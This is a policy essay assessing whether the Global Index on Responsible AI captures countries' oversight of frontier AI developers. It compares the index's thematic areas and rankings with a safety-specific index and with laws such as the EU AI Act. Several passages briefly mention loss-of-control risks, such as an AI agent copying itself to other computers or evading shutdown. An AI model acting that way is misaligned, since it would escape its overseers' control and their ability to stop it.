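Human oversight can mean that a person reviews a decision or can stop the whole system. *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online guide to trustworthy AI, covers both. At one level, people can intervene during a system's design and then monitor how it runs. At a higher level, called human-in-command, they oversee its wider effects on society and decide when, or whether, to use it. According to the guide, public enforcers must also be able to exercise oversight, which is the basis for a regulator's power to halt a deployment.

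The examples in the 2024 report are about individual decisions. The Philippines' House Bill No. 7913 would let people choose a human alternative to an AI system where suitable, get prompt human help when a system malfunctions, and challenge the system's effects on them. Croatia's labour law similarly guarantees workers human involvement. The Global Center on AI Governance also introduces its briefs on the first edition's data by asking how to make "AI-driven decisions" uphold human rights.

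Reviewing decisions does little against loss of control. A bank employee can correct a wrongly refused loan because the customer complains and the employee receives the file, but an AI agent copying itself to other computers produces no file for anyone to review.

The UNESCO principle comes closer to covering loss of control. It says people may hand control to AI systems in limited contexts, but the choice must remain theirs, and as a rule they should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI. The principle concerns control that people give up deliberately, whereas loss of control happens without their agreement. Still, requiring developers to be able to shut their models down fully would serve the principle well. California's legislature passed such a requirement for the most powerful models in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. A similar national law would very likely count as human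 oversight.

The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. This works because the tool runs on computers that the employer or its supplier controls. A shutdown rule for frontier models would also have to deal with stolen copies and with agents that evade the shutdown. The indicator's title, "Human Oversight and Determination", gives researchers no reason to ask whether a rule covers these cases.

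### Whether "harm" includes mass casualties

The Proportionality and Do No Harm indicator combines a proportionality test with the principle of avoiding harm. Under the test, as ForHumanity's *BOK Proportionality Study* (2025) explains it, an AI system must not go beyond what is strictly necessary for a legitimate aim. The 2024 report gives an example from India, where an activist petitioned the Telangana High Court in 2021 over police use of facial recognition. The court took up the case, and Adams and colleagues write that the case highlighted the need for safeguards to keep such use "accountable and proportionate".

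A court can apply this test to facial recognition because the police have an aim, such as finding a suspect, and the court can ask whether scanning everybody's face goes too far. A frontier model has no single aim to measure it against, because its developer sells it for thousands of purposes, most of them legitimate. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon will not apply a proportionality test.

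The "do no harm" half fits much better. UNESCO asks for risk assessment and preventive measures wherever AI might harm people, communities, "society at large" or the environment. Mass casualties are harm to society at large. The principle also calls for a human to make the final decision where the effects may be irreversible, as those of a catastrophe may be. But the only uses it singles out for prohibition are social scoring and mass surveillance, both of which governments do to their own citizens.

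So harm does include mass casualties, but it doesn't single them out from other injuries. A law against AI-assisted weapons could count here, and so could a ban on social scoring. A country with only the weapons law would get much the same scores as a country with only the ban.

### Impact assessments and dangerous-capability tests

Adams and colleagues found government frameworks for impact assessments in 43 countries, nine more than had frameworks for safety. They describe these assessments as a way to measure "the real and potential harm of AI systems" and list them among the mechanisms that protect human rights. UNESCO also wants assessments to identify effects on human rights, especially those of marginalised people, and on labour and the environment.

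The 2024 report gives the example of Brazil, whose AI strategy calls for assessments of safety and environmental effects as well as human rights, and whose Congress was then considering a bill, No. 2338 of 2023, with a section on impact assessments. "Potential harm" and "safety" could both cover dangerous capabilities, so this area is probably the best fit for a testing law outside the safety area itself.

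But an impact assessment usually starts from a planned use, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation starts from the model. A benefits agency that wants to use AI to detect fraud would ask whom the system will affect, how often it will wrongly flag honest people, and what they can do about it. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers might ask the model to solve the practical problems that stop an amateur from growing a pathogen, and compare its answers with those of experts.

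The work also falls to different people. The agency can study its own fraud system, but it can't easily find out what virology information the underlying model can provide, and has no particular reason to try. If all 43 frameworks were about planned uses, every public body in those countries could fully comply without anyone testing a frontier model. The 2024 report doesn't give the number of frameworks that apply to a model before anyone has chosen a use for it.

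### Accountability and transparency

Responsibility and Accountability could cover several frontier measures. UNESCO's principle of the same name calls for audits, due diligence and the protection of whistle-blowers. An independent audit of a developer's safety claims would fit, as would a duty to report serious incidents. A law protecting a developer's employees who report severe risks would fit better here than under Labour Protection, whose examples concern AI's effects on ordinary workers.

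Accountability works best when somebody can pay for the harm. Suppose a company worth $100 billion releases a model that contributes to a disaster costing $10 trillion. Even if a court takes everything the company has, that covers only 1% of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company far too little reason to be careful. This is a strong argument for rules that apply before release, such as testing, but a country could score well on accountability with a liability law alone.

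Kumar and colleagues describe accountability frameworks as "clearer pathways for addressing AI-related harms", which also suggests action after harm has occurred. Developing countries averaged 31.45 in this area, about half the average for developed countries. Neither average measures whether the frameworks apply before or after something goes wrong.

Under Transparency and Explainability, the obvious candidate is a law requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. UNESCO wants people to know when AI has influenced a decision about them and why, but it also mentions information about whether safety measures are in place. Kumar and colleagues also connect transparency to security, arguing that AI systems are harder to audit for vulnerabilities without it. They report average scores of 73.18 for developed countries, 35.22 for developing countries and 1.89 for underdeveloped countries.

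Transparency can also conflict with frontier safety. A full account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack would help an attacker, so a sensible law would require the details to go to a regulator and only a summary to be published. Protecting model weights from theft requires keeping them secret, while the UNESCO text suggests that developers may have to share code or datasets where AI seriously threatens human rights. A researcher who took this area's title literally could reasonably leave out a rule on weight security.

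The second edition's clearest counterpart to the transparency area is an indicator on public disclosure of the AI systems that government uses. This indicator is narrower because it does not cover a private developer's safety framework. Unless another indicator covers private developers, the second edition has no place to credit such a framework for transparency, whereas the first edition could.

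### National policies and international agreements

A national AI policy can discuss any subject, including loss of control. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the UK government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning highly capable AI whose goals conflict with human ones. Few other national strategies of that time made a similar statement.

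Such a passage probably did not raise the UK's score. Adams and colleagues found that most national strategies were unenforceable and that few included a broad range of responsible AI principles. They counted a country as having a strategy whether the strategy was about superhuman machines or AI in farming. The second edition still tracks national policies, and nothing in the published results suggests that it assesses how they address severe risks.

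International Cooperation was the highest-scoring area in every region. According to Adams and colleagues, most countries scored highly by citing their adoption of the UNESCO Recommendation and their commitment to support the tools for carrying it out. Membership of the Global Partnership on AI, which included 29 countries, also counted.

Adopting the Recommendation can't have been enough on its own to earn a high score, at least after adjustment. All 193 of UNESCO's member states adopted it, yet Kumar and colleagues report average scores of 52.21 for developing countries and 17.56 for underdeveloped ones. The coefficients may explain part of the gap. A country that earned 70 on the evidence would end up with only 17.5 under the lowest coefficient, although the quality of its courts has little to do with whether it adopted the Recommendation.

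The Bletchley Declaration is a good test of whether an agreement on frontier risk would score higher. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed it on 1 November 2023, the last day of the evidence window. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named the risks that the 18 areas leave out. It would surely have counted as international cooperation.

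But it would probably not have earned more than the UNESCO Recommendation. Both are non-binding, and there is no sign that the scoring rules gave extra points based on the danger an agreement addresses. Many countries also had little room to improve. Developed countries averaged 79.56 in this area, so even a perfect score would add only about one point to a typical developed country's total. The same limit would apply to a binding treaty on frontier models.

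The 2024 report's advice differs in emphasis from Bletchley's. Adams and colleagues urge the countries scoring above 75 to use their influence to help "bridge the AI divide", the gap between countries that benefit from AI and those that don't. A country could pursue this worthwhile aim without discussing catastrophic misuse.

The second edition has clearer counterparts for transparency and national policy than for the other candidates. Human oversight and accountability would fit under Ethics and Sustainability, and impact assessments under Trust and Safety, but a dimension's name does not show which indicators it contains. None of the five names suggests international cooperation. If the second edition covers these subjects in terms as general as the first edition's, the conclusions about them would not change.

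Countries also tend to do fairly well in the candidate areas. A chart in the 2024 report lists all 19 areas, apparently from highest score to lowest, and all seven candidates come above Safety, Accuracy and Reliability, which is twelfth. One likely reason is that a general statement of ethics can mention oversight, accountability and transparency in a few lines.

### A law on testing for biological weapons

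Suppose a country passes a law on frontier models. Before releasing one, a developer must test whether it gives people without specialist training real help in making a biological weapon. The developer must send the results to a regulator, which can block the release.

The law would almost certainly earn credit under Safety, Accuracy and Reliability. It would probably also earn credit under Impact Assessments, because the test assesses potential harm, and under Responsibility and Accountability, because the developer has to answer to a regulator.

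Whether the law would earn credit in three other areas depends on the details or on how sympathetic the researcher is. It could count under Proportionality and Do No Harm for preventing harm, under Human Oversight for letting the regulator block a release, and under Transparency for requiring the developer to report results. The case for Transparency would be much stronger if the developer also had to publish a summary.

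A single law on one danger is unlikely to count under the National AI Policy indicator, and it would count under International Cooperation only if it implemented an agreement with other countries.

Each area can add about 2.1 points to a country's total through the framework pillar if the country starts from zero in that area and has a coefficient of 1. The table compares the law with a non-binding ethics guideline that has a paragraph each on safety, oversight, harm, accountability, transparency, privacy, bias and children. The value of a guideline relative to a law is unknown, so the comparison is based on the assumption that the guideline earns half marks in each area.

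| Measure | Areas that credit it | Marks in each area | Points added to the index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing law, strict reading | 1 | 100 | 2.1 |
| Testing law, likely reading | 3 | 100 | 6.3 |
| Testing law, generous reading | 6 | 100 | 12.6 |
| Ethics guideline | 8 | 50 | 8.4 |

On the likely reading, the non-binding guideline scores higher than the law. If a guideline earns half as many marks as a law in each area, it needs to cover more than six areas to outscore a law that counts in three. If it earns a quarter as many, it needs to cover more than twelve. A government could cover more than six with little effort by restating UNESCO's principles in its own guideline.

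The law would probably score higher within a single area, since the researchers apparently recorded which frameworks were enforceable. But neither Adams and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues confirm that enforceability earned extra points.

A government might earn credit in both pillars by circulating a draft, without passing the law. Under the safety definition, a draft policy can count as a framework, and drafting a bill or policy can count as a government action. The Brazilian and Philippine bills that Adams and colleagues praise were also only proposals at the time. In the second edition, where researchers look for evidence of implementation, a law with a working regulator should have a clearer advantage over a draft.

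The guideline's higher total is not a mistake, because the guideline touches on eight subjects that the index was built to measure, while the testing law addresses one danger that falls outside them. But to a reader interested in frontier safety, the country with the guideline would seem to be ahead.

### Crediting a measure and revealing its absence

An indicator can credit a measure if having the measure raises a country's score. It can reveal the absence of a measure if a reader can tell from the result that a country lacks it. An indicator can do the first without the second, just as learning Welsh can raise a pupil's overall mark for languages, though a good mark doesn't show whether the pupil knows any Welsh.

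A testing law can raise a country's score in the safety area and in the eight areas in the table, but so can many other documents. A high score therefore does not show that a country has such a law, and a low score does not rule one out, because a country might have a strict testing law and nothing else.

The lack of any framework is more informative. In the first edition, 104 of the 138 countries had no government framework on AI safety. If researchers would have counted a testing law as a framework and did not overlook any, none of those 104 countries had a testing law in November 2023. In the other 34, the framework could have been a testing law, a guideline on industrial plants or a plan for technical standards. The index can therefore show that a country had no testing law only if the country had no government framework on AI safety, and a country that hosts a frontier developer is unlikely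 to be in that group.

This limits how other researchers can use the scores. Kumar and colleagues begin their study by calling the management of long-term and existential risks "paramount", and cite a 2021 paper by Turchin and Denkenberger that classifies dozens of ways AI could cause a global catastrophe. Their results cover privacy, transparency, accountability, cooperation and children. Because no area in the index names catastrophic risk, they could not use the scores to compare countries on it directly.

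An indicator can show that a country lacks a particular safeguard only if it includes a narrow question and the index publishes each country's answer. One such question would be whether national law requires developers to test frontier models for help with biological weapons before release. The first edition's questionnaire was already so long that one more question would have added little work, and researchers in most countries could have answered this one quickly.

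Searching the open data for testing laws would not establish which countries lack them, because a missing document can mean either that the country has no such law or that the researcher did not think to submit it. A "no" to a direct question on the questionnaire, however, means that somebody looked for such a law.

Narrow questions can become outdated. If developers find a better safeguard than testing before release, a country that requires the new safeguard instead would still have to answer "no". A broad area leaves room to credit a rule that nobody had thought of when the team wrote the questionnaire. Each area in the first edition had 98 questions, so GIRAI could have included a few narrow ones under Safety or Impact Assessments and kept the areas broad.

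## What a country's rank says about its oversight of frontier developers

The Netherlands came first in GIRAI's first edition with a score of 86.16, according to *Netherlands ranks #1 in the new Global Index on Responsible AI*, a page from the city marketing organisation I amsterdam. Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States took the next four places, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *AI Governance Fails to Deliver* (2024). The United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, ranked below three countries with no frontier developer to regulate.

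Norway came first in the second edition with 74.66, followed by Italy (72.71), Ireland (71.39), France (70.32) and the Netherlands (69.58). Of these, only France has a company that is arguably a frontier developer. The UK came seventh. The press release from the Global Center on AI Governance doesn't give the UK's score, but it must be between those of the Netherlands and Brazil, which came 11th with 63.3.

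The press release also leaves out the ranks of most countries below the top 15, but Nigeria's position (38th, with 45.93) helps narrow them down. At least 20 countries scored higher than the United States (53.34), which ranks between 21st and 34th. Japan (55.66) is between 18th and 31st, and South Korea (47.69) is between 24th and 37th. China scored 43.58, less than Nigeria, New Zealand and Singapore, and can't be higher than 41st.

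The two countries with the most frontier developers are well down the table. Their ranks may reflect weak rules for these companies, or may have nothing to do with those rules. South Korea passed one of the first national laws with safety duties for very large AI models, but scored four points lower than the Kyrgyz Republic, which has no such models to regulate.

### Which frontier measures could count

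A measure can earn credit only if it falls inside an evidence window and, at least under the first edition's rule, is national or federal. The table shows whether the main frontier measures meet both conditions.

| Measure | Key dates | Could it count? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI safety | Signed 30 October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Yes in 2024, probably not in 2026 |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Yes, as international cooperation in 2024 |
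| UK AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 | Only in 2026 |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024 | In 2026, as a non-binding framework |
| EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models | In force August 2024, duties apply from August 2025 | In 2026, if EU law counts |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Passed December 2024, in force January 2026 | In 2026, but with little evidence of implementation |
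| California's frontier law | Signed 29 September 2025, in force January 2026 | No, because it is a state law |
| New York's frontier law | Signed December 2025, in force January 2027 | No, on both tests |
| Illinois | No frontier law by 30 September 2025 | No, on both tests |

President Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before the first window closed, so it could count toward the 2024 ranking if the American researcher submitted it in time. The United States might have ranked fifth even without it, because the White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022 and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had issued a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023.

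President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to the *United States AI Policy Guide*, a reference site written partly with AI. *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026), from the Indian policy think tank Takshashila Institution, also describes a rollback of most Biden-era safety rules. The order was in force for about 15 of the second window's 23 months, but not at the end. The Center reports implementation only for cases "where frameworks are active", which suggests that a revoked order earned no credit.

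The United States still had some federal measures that could count as evidence. The OECD's Policy Navigator, a database of AI policies, lists America's AI Action Plan of 2025, which recommends that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The federal AI safety institute also continued, under a new name and with a different emphasis. Neither the plan nor the institute requires developers to do anything.

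The loss of the order may partly explain the American fall from fifth place to 21st or lower. But the order also covered workers, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI, and GIRAI covers those subjects far more than it covers safety tests on frontier models. The redesign of the index could also account for some of the fall.

The *Global Index for AI Safety*, a ranking of countries made in Beijing, dates the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute to 2 November 2023, the day after the first window of the Global Index on Responsible AI closed. The UK therefore came fourth in 2024 without any credit for the institute, although the taskforce that preceded it could have counted.

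The second edition could credit the UK's institute, one of the best-known bodies for testing frontier models, but the UK still fell three places to seventh. Other countries' progress and the index's new design probably explain the fall better than any change in the UK's work on these models.

The UK government has relied on this institute and on cooperation from companies, and has no law specifically for frontier developers. Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026) describes the government's attitude to AI as laissez-faire and closely aligned with that of the United States. Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, wrote the report to help the Netherlands learn from countries with strong AI policies or particular strengths in areas such as AI safety, and chose the UK, Denmark, France and Singapore. Singapore scored 45.21 in GIRAI, about 24 points less than the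 Netherlands, so Clingendael evidently didn't think a country had to rank higher than the Netherlands to be worth learning from.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Parliament passed the act well inside the second window, but it took effect almost four months after the window closed. A researcher could therefore record a binding framework but find little evidence that anyone was carrying it out. The country's AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024, could also count.

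Japan set up its institute in February 2024 and passed an AI law in May 2025. The law mainly promotes AI and has no penalties for developers, yet Japan scored eight points higher than South Korea. The scores don't reflect which country's law is stricter, though they may be accurate about everything else the two governments do.

China's framework describes risks that few national documents mention. It warns that AI could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, and that future systems might copy themselves and try to take control from humans. These risks are close to what the frontier safety field calls catastrophic misuse and loss of control. However, the framework is only guidance, and GIRAI has no known indicator that would score it higher than guidance on ordinary software errors.

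China also has binding rules for public generative AI services, which deal largely with content. Its low score could partly reflect the limits on its civil society, because the second edition has a pillar for civil society engagement. Readers can't conclude from the score alone that Chinese developers face fewer rules than American ones.

The Takshashila Institution says states have taken over as the main regulators of AI in the United States. California's law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Governor Newsom signed it one day before the second window closed, so the date alone wouldn't have excluded it. New York's law has similar aims, but the governor signed it in December, after the window closed. Illinois had no frontier law when the window closed, and a later one would be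 subject to the same national-or-federal rule.

Another index does seem to count state laws. MLex's *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* reports that these laws helped the United States reach the middle of an annual ranking based on democracy and human rights. The description fits the AI and Democratic Values Index. A rights-based index can therefore be designed to count state laws, and that choice could matter a great deal for a country whose frontier rules are mostly state laws.

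### How EU law reaches countries without a frontier developer

The EU's AI Act places more extensive duties on frontier developers than any other measure in the table. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to break its safeguards. The developer must also reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, eight weeks before the second window closed.

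A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, dates the code's publication to 10 July 2025, so it was also in time.

Neither Adams and colleagues nor the Center's 2026 press release explains how EU law affects a member state's score. Researchers could have credited the Act directly to all 27 members, or credited each member only for the national laws and bodies that help carry it out. The 2026 ranking suggests that EU law counts in one of these ways, because eleven of the top 15 countries are EU members, including Latvia, Estonia and Bulgaria, which are not obvious leaders in national AI policy.

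This evidence is circumstantial. EU members also share data protection law, and most have fairly strong institutions. Norway and the UK did well without belonging to the EU. Norway plans to apply the AI Act through its wider agreement with the EU, but had only a draft law when the window closed. The draft may have earned some credit, since the first edition accepted draft policies in its safety area.

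If researchers credited the EU AI Act directly, Bulgaria and France earned the same credit for its frontier duties, although only France is home to a developer that might be subject to them. Equal credit is defensible for most of the Act, because a Bulgarian jobseeker gets the same protection from a biased hiring tool as a French one, and Bulgarian authorities have to enforce it. But the European Commission's AI Office enforces the frontier duties for the whole EU, so Bulgaria could earn credit for rules it doesn't enforce itself and that apply to companies based elsewhere.

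If the index credited only national measures, an EU member state could seem to have no frontier rules even though every frontier developer that sells models there has binding duties. This would be especially odd for Ireland, since several American AI companies have their European headquarters in Dublin.

The best solution would be to record EU law separately from national law. A reader could then see that Bulgaria has frontier rules but did not have to write or enforce them. The Center publishes country-level data, so readers can start to check how researchers treated the Act by comparing the entries for two or three small member states.

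### An index built for AI safety

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and his colleagues released the *Global Index for AI Safety* on 7 February 2025, just before the AI summit in Paris. Their institutions include the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and a national science programme and Beijing's city government paid for the work. The index covers 40 countries and has six pillars:

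- Governance environment: a country's cybersecurity and the number of AI safety incidents there, with more incidents lowering the score.
- National institutions: whether the country has an AI safety institute, laboratory or network.
- Governance instruments: laws and technical or policy frameworks on AI safety.
- Research: papers and patents on AI safety.
- International participation: involvement in ten activities, including the Bletchley Declaration and meetings of safety institutes.
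- Existential safety preemption: plans by governments and companies to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival.

The results look very different from GIRAI's.

| Country | GIRAI 2026 score | GIRAI 2026 rank (of 135) | AI safety score, 2025 | AI safety rank (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 74.66 | 1 | 22.8 | 28 |
| Italy | 72.71 | 2 | 27.7 | 14 |
| Ireland | 71.39 | 3 | 22.4 | 29 |
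| France | 70.32 | 4 | 54.5 | 8 |
| Netherlands | 69.58 | 5 | 40.2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 63.3 to 69.58 | 7 | 74.6 | 2 |
| Japan | 55.66 | 18 to 31 | 66.6 | 5 |
| United States | 53.34 | 21 to 34 | 76.0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 47.69 | 24 to 37 | 70.3 | 4 |
| China | 43.58 | 41 or lower | 72.7 | 3 |

Norway had no AI safety institute and no instruments that Zeng and colleagues counted, and it hadn't signed the Bletchley Declaration. Its only mark for international participation was for a statement on extinction risk that individuals had signed.

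Published results give the order of 19 countries in both indexes. The rank correlation is about −0.4, where 1 means the two orders match and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The correlation across all 40 countries is probably less negative, because the Center's press release concentrates on leading countries and the 19 therefore leave out most of those that might do badly in both.

Zeng and colleagues' ranking is closer to what a reader interested in frontier safety might expect, but it also has serious problems. Most of the laws in it concern cybersecurity or online safety. The entry for the United States lists a 2015 Senate bill on sharing information about cyber threats and the standards agency's voluntary framework. The United States ranked first less than three weeks after Trump revoked the executive order. A high rank in this index evidently doesn't require binding rules for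 frontier developers either.

The list for France contains no law, only a self-assessment guide. The EU AI Act had been in force for six months by then, though its duties for frontier developers did not yet apply. Zeng and colleagues mention the EU's AI Office among safety institutions, but apparently gave member states no legal credit for the Act. This helps explain why Ireland and Italy do so much worse here than in GIRAI.

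Argentina ranked 13th, ahead of Italy. Its Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, which the security ministry set up to use AI against crime, is one of the eleven national safety institutions on the list. The unit has little to do with testing models, and a human rights index would have good reason to treat it as a possible source of harm.

The summary also contains a small error. It lists New Zealand among nine countries with both a law and a framework, but the appendix shows no law for New Zealand and shows both for Singapore.

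The pillar on existential safety comes closest to measuring what GIRAI lacks. Government plans count for 60% of its score, and Zeng and colleagues found none in any of the 40 countries. The other 40% comes from grades that the Future of Life Institute gave to six companies in 2024. Anthropic got the best grade, a D+, and three companies got an F. Only the United States, the UK and China had a company on the list, so the pillar can't distinguish between the other 37 countries. A country also gets points for hosting a developer with weak plans, but none if it has no developer.

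Zeng and colleagues asked about existential risk and published the answer "None" for the UK. That seems harsh, since the UK's institute studies loss of control, but it is a specific claim that readers can dispute. GIRAI does not publish a comparable claim.

Chinese researchers have tended to place China near the top. In the *AGILE Index* (2025), the broader governance ranking from which the safety index derives its framework, China came second to the United States among 14 countries. The *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) expanded that study to 40 countries. China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) describes another Chinese governance index, released in July 2026, that also ranks the United States first and China second.

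National loyalty may partly explain this result, but the choice of measures alone could produce it. China accounts for 28.8% of the AI safety papers that Zeng and colleagues counted, slightly more than the United States. Any index that gives credit for research volume will raise both countries' scores, while giving credit for a free civil society will lower China's.

Indexes with similar aims can also disagree. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), an American research centre's rights-based ranking of 80 countries, ranked Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the UK highest. A year later, GIRAI placed South Korea no higher than 24th. The difference between human rights and frontier safety therefore can't explain all of the gap between GIRAI and the safety index.

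### GIRAI inside another index

The *Internet Accountability Compass* uses GIRAI as one of its 12 indicators, so GIRAI's gaps can carry over into it. Researchers at the European University Institute in Florence built the Compass to compare how countries carry out their commitments on digital policy. The indicators all come from existing datasets and are split into four groups of three. GIRAI is in the "responsibility and sustainability" group, with an index of digital trade and a monitor of electronic waste.

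All 12 indicators have equal weight, so GIRAI makes up a third of its group's score and a twelfth of the total. In the first edition, one thematic area could add at most 5.3 points to a country's GIRAI score. If the Compass uses that score unchanged, that area can add about 1.8 points to the group score and 0.4 to the total, so even a perfect set of frontier rules that counted in only one area might not change the total once it is rounded to a whole number.

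The Compass uses data collected up to 1 April 2025, when only GIRAI's first edition was available. Its information on AI governance therefore stopped in November 2023, before the UK's institute opened and before the EU passed the AI Act. The Compass also includes Freedom House's Freedom in the World ratings, and GIRAI's coefficients already use Freedom House data, so a country with few political freedoms can lose points twice. The Compass's makers acknowledge that such overlaps may give some factors extra weight.

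The Global Index on Responsible AI places countries in four broad bands, such as "On Track" and "Off Course", instead of ranking them, and advises readers to consider national circumstances. This limits the effect of small errors in the scores, but readers may still see the word "responsibility" and wrongly assume that it includes oversight of the most powerful AI models.

### What a reader can infer from a rank

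A high rank is reasonable evidence that a government has acted on many of the index's subjects. Germany came second in 2024. *Launch of the Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), a page from the German development ministry's digital programme, BMZ Digital.Global, attributes this to Germany performing well in 17 of the 19 thematic areas. Readers can't tell from the rank alone which two areas were weak, or whether safety was one of them.

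Large differences in score mean more than small ones. The gap between Norway's 74.66 and the African average of 22 reflects a real difference in how much AI policy the governments have, even though richer countries have an advantage. The two-point gap between Norway and Italy could come from a single document that one researcher found and another missed.

Changes in a country's rank between editions are harder to interpret. Nigeria's technology minister, quoted in Premium Times, celebrated the country's rise of 42 places as the result of deliberate work on AI. Nigeria did adopt new policies, including a national AI strategy in 2025, but the index's pillars, indicators and list of countries also changed. The minister also linked the ranking to Nigeria's ambition to shape how the world deploys AI. *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index* (Whitehead, 2026) warns that leading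 on governance is different from deploying AI.

A country's rank is not a sound basis for judging its oversight of frontier developers. Governments earn most of their points on other subjects, so a conclusion drawn from rank would be correct only by luck. The rankings do not show that Norway supervises frontier developers better than the United States, or that China supervises them worse than Nigeria. Nor does the United States' fifth place in 2024 support a defense of American policy.

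*Why the Global Index on Responsible AI Matters for Wikimedians* (2026), a post on the Wikimedia community's blog, Diff, argues that the index offers no single verdict on how well a country governs AI, and that its value lies in exposing gaps, such as a national strategy without any means of public participation. That is a sensible way to use the detailed results. But the Center also gives each country an overall score and ranks the countries, so it should expect ministers to treat the score as a verdict.

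The legal texts are a much better starting point than a country's rank for judging its oversight of frontier developers, since only a few countries host these companies. The Future of Life Institute grades the companies' own behavior on six subjects, including existential safety. Those grades don't measure government oversight either, but they can show where companies have done little on their own.

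### The charge of blindness

Someone who believes that advanced AI could kill millions of people may find GIRAI's ranking absurd. It puts Norway first in responsible AI but has no known indicator for catastrophic risk, the danger this reader would most expect it to measure.

Adams and colleagues designed GIRAI to measure what countries do to protect human rights, and they don't claim that it measures catastrophic risk. For most governments, rules on welfare algorithms or children's data are far more urgent than rules for frontier developers they don't host. An index can measure human rights protections well and still provide no information about frontier safety.

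This is a good defence of the ranking, but a weaker one of how the Center presents it. In its 2024 press release, the Center called the Netherlands "the global leader in responsible AI practices". That is a much broader claim than saying its government had many relevant policies. In its 2026 press release, the Center criticised governments for treating AI safety as a technical problem. If the Center judges AI safety as a whole, readers can reasonably expect to know which parts of it the index covers.

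The index doesn't measure catastrophic risk, but Adams and colleagues don't include it in their list of what they did not measure. A reader has to work this out from the indicators, and most people who see a country's rank in a newspaper will never look at them.
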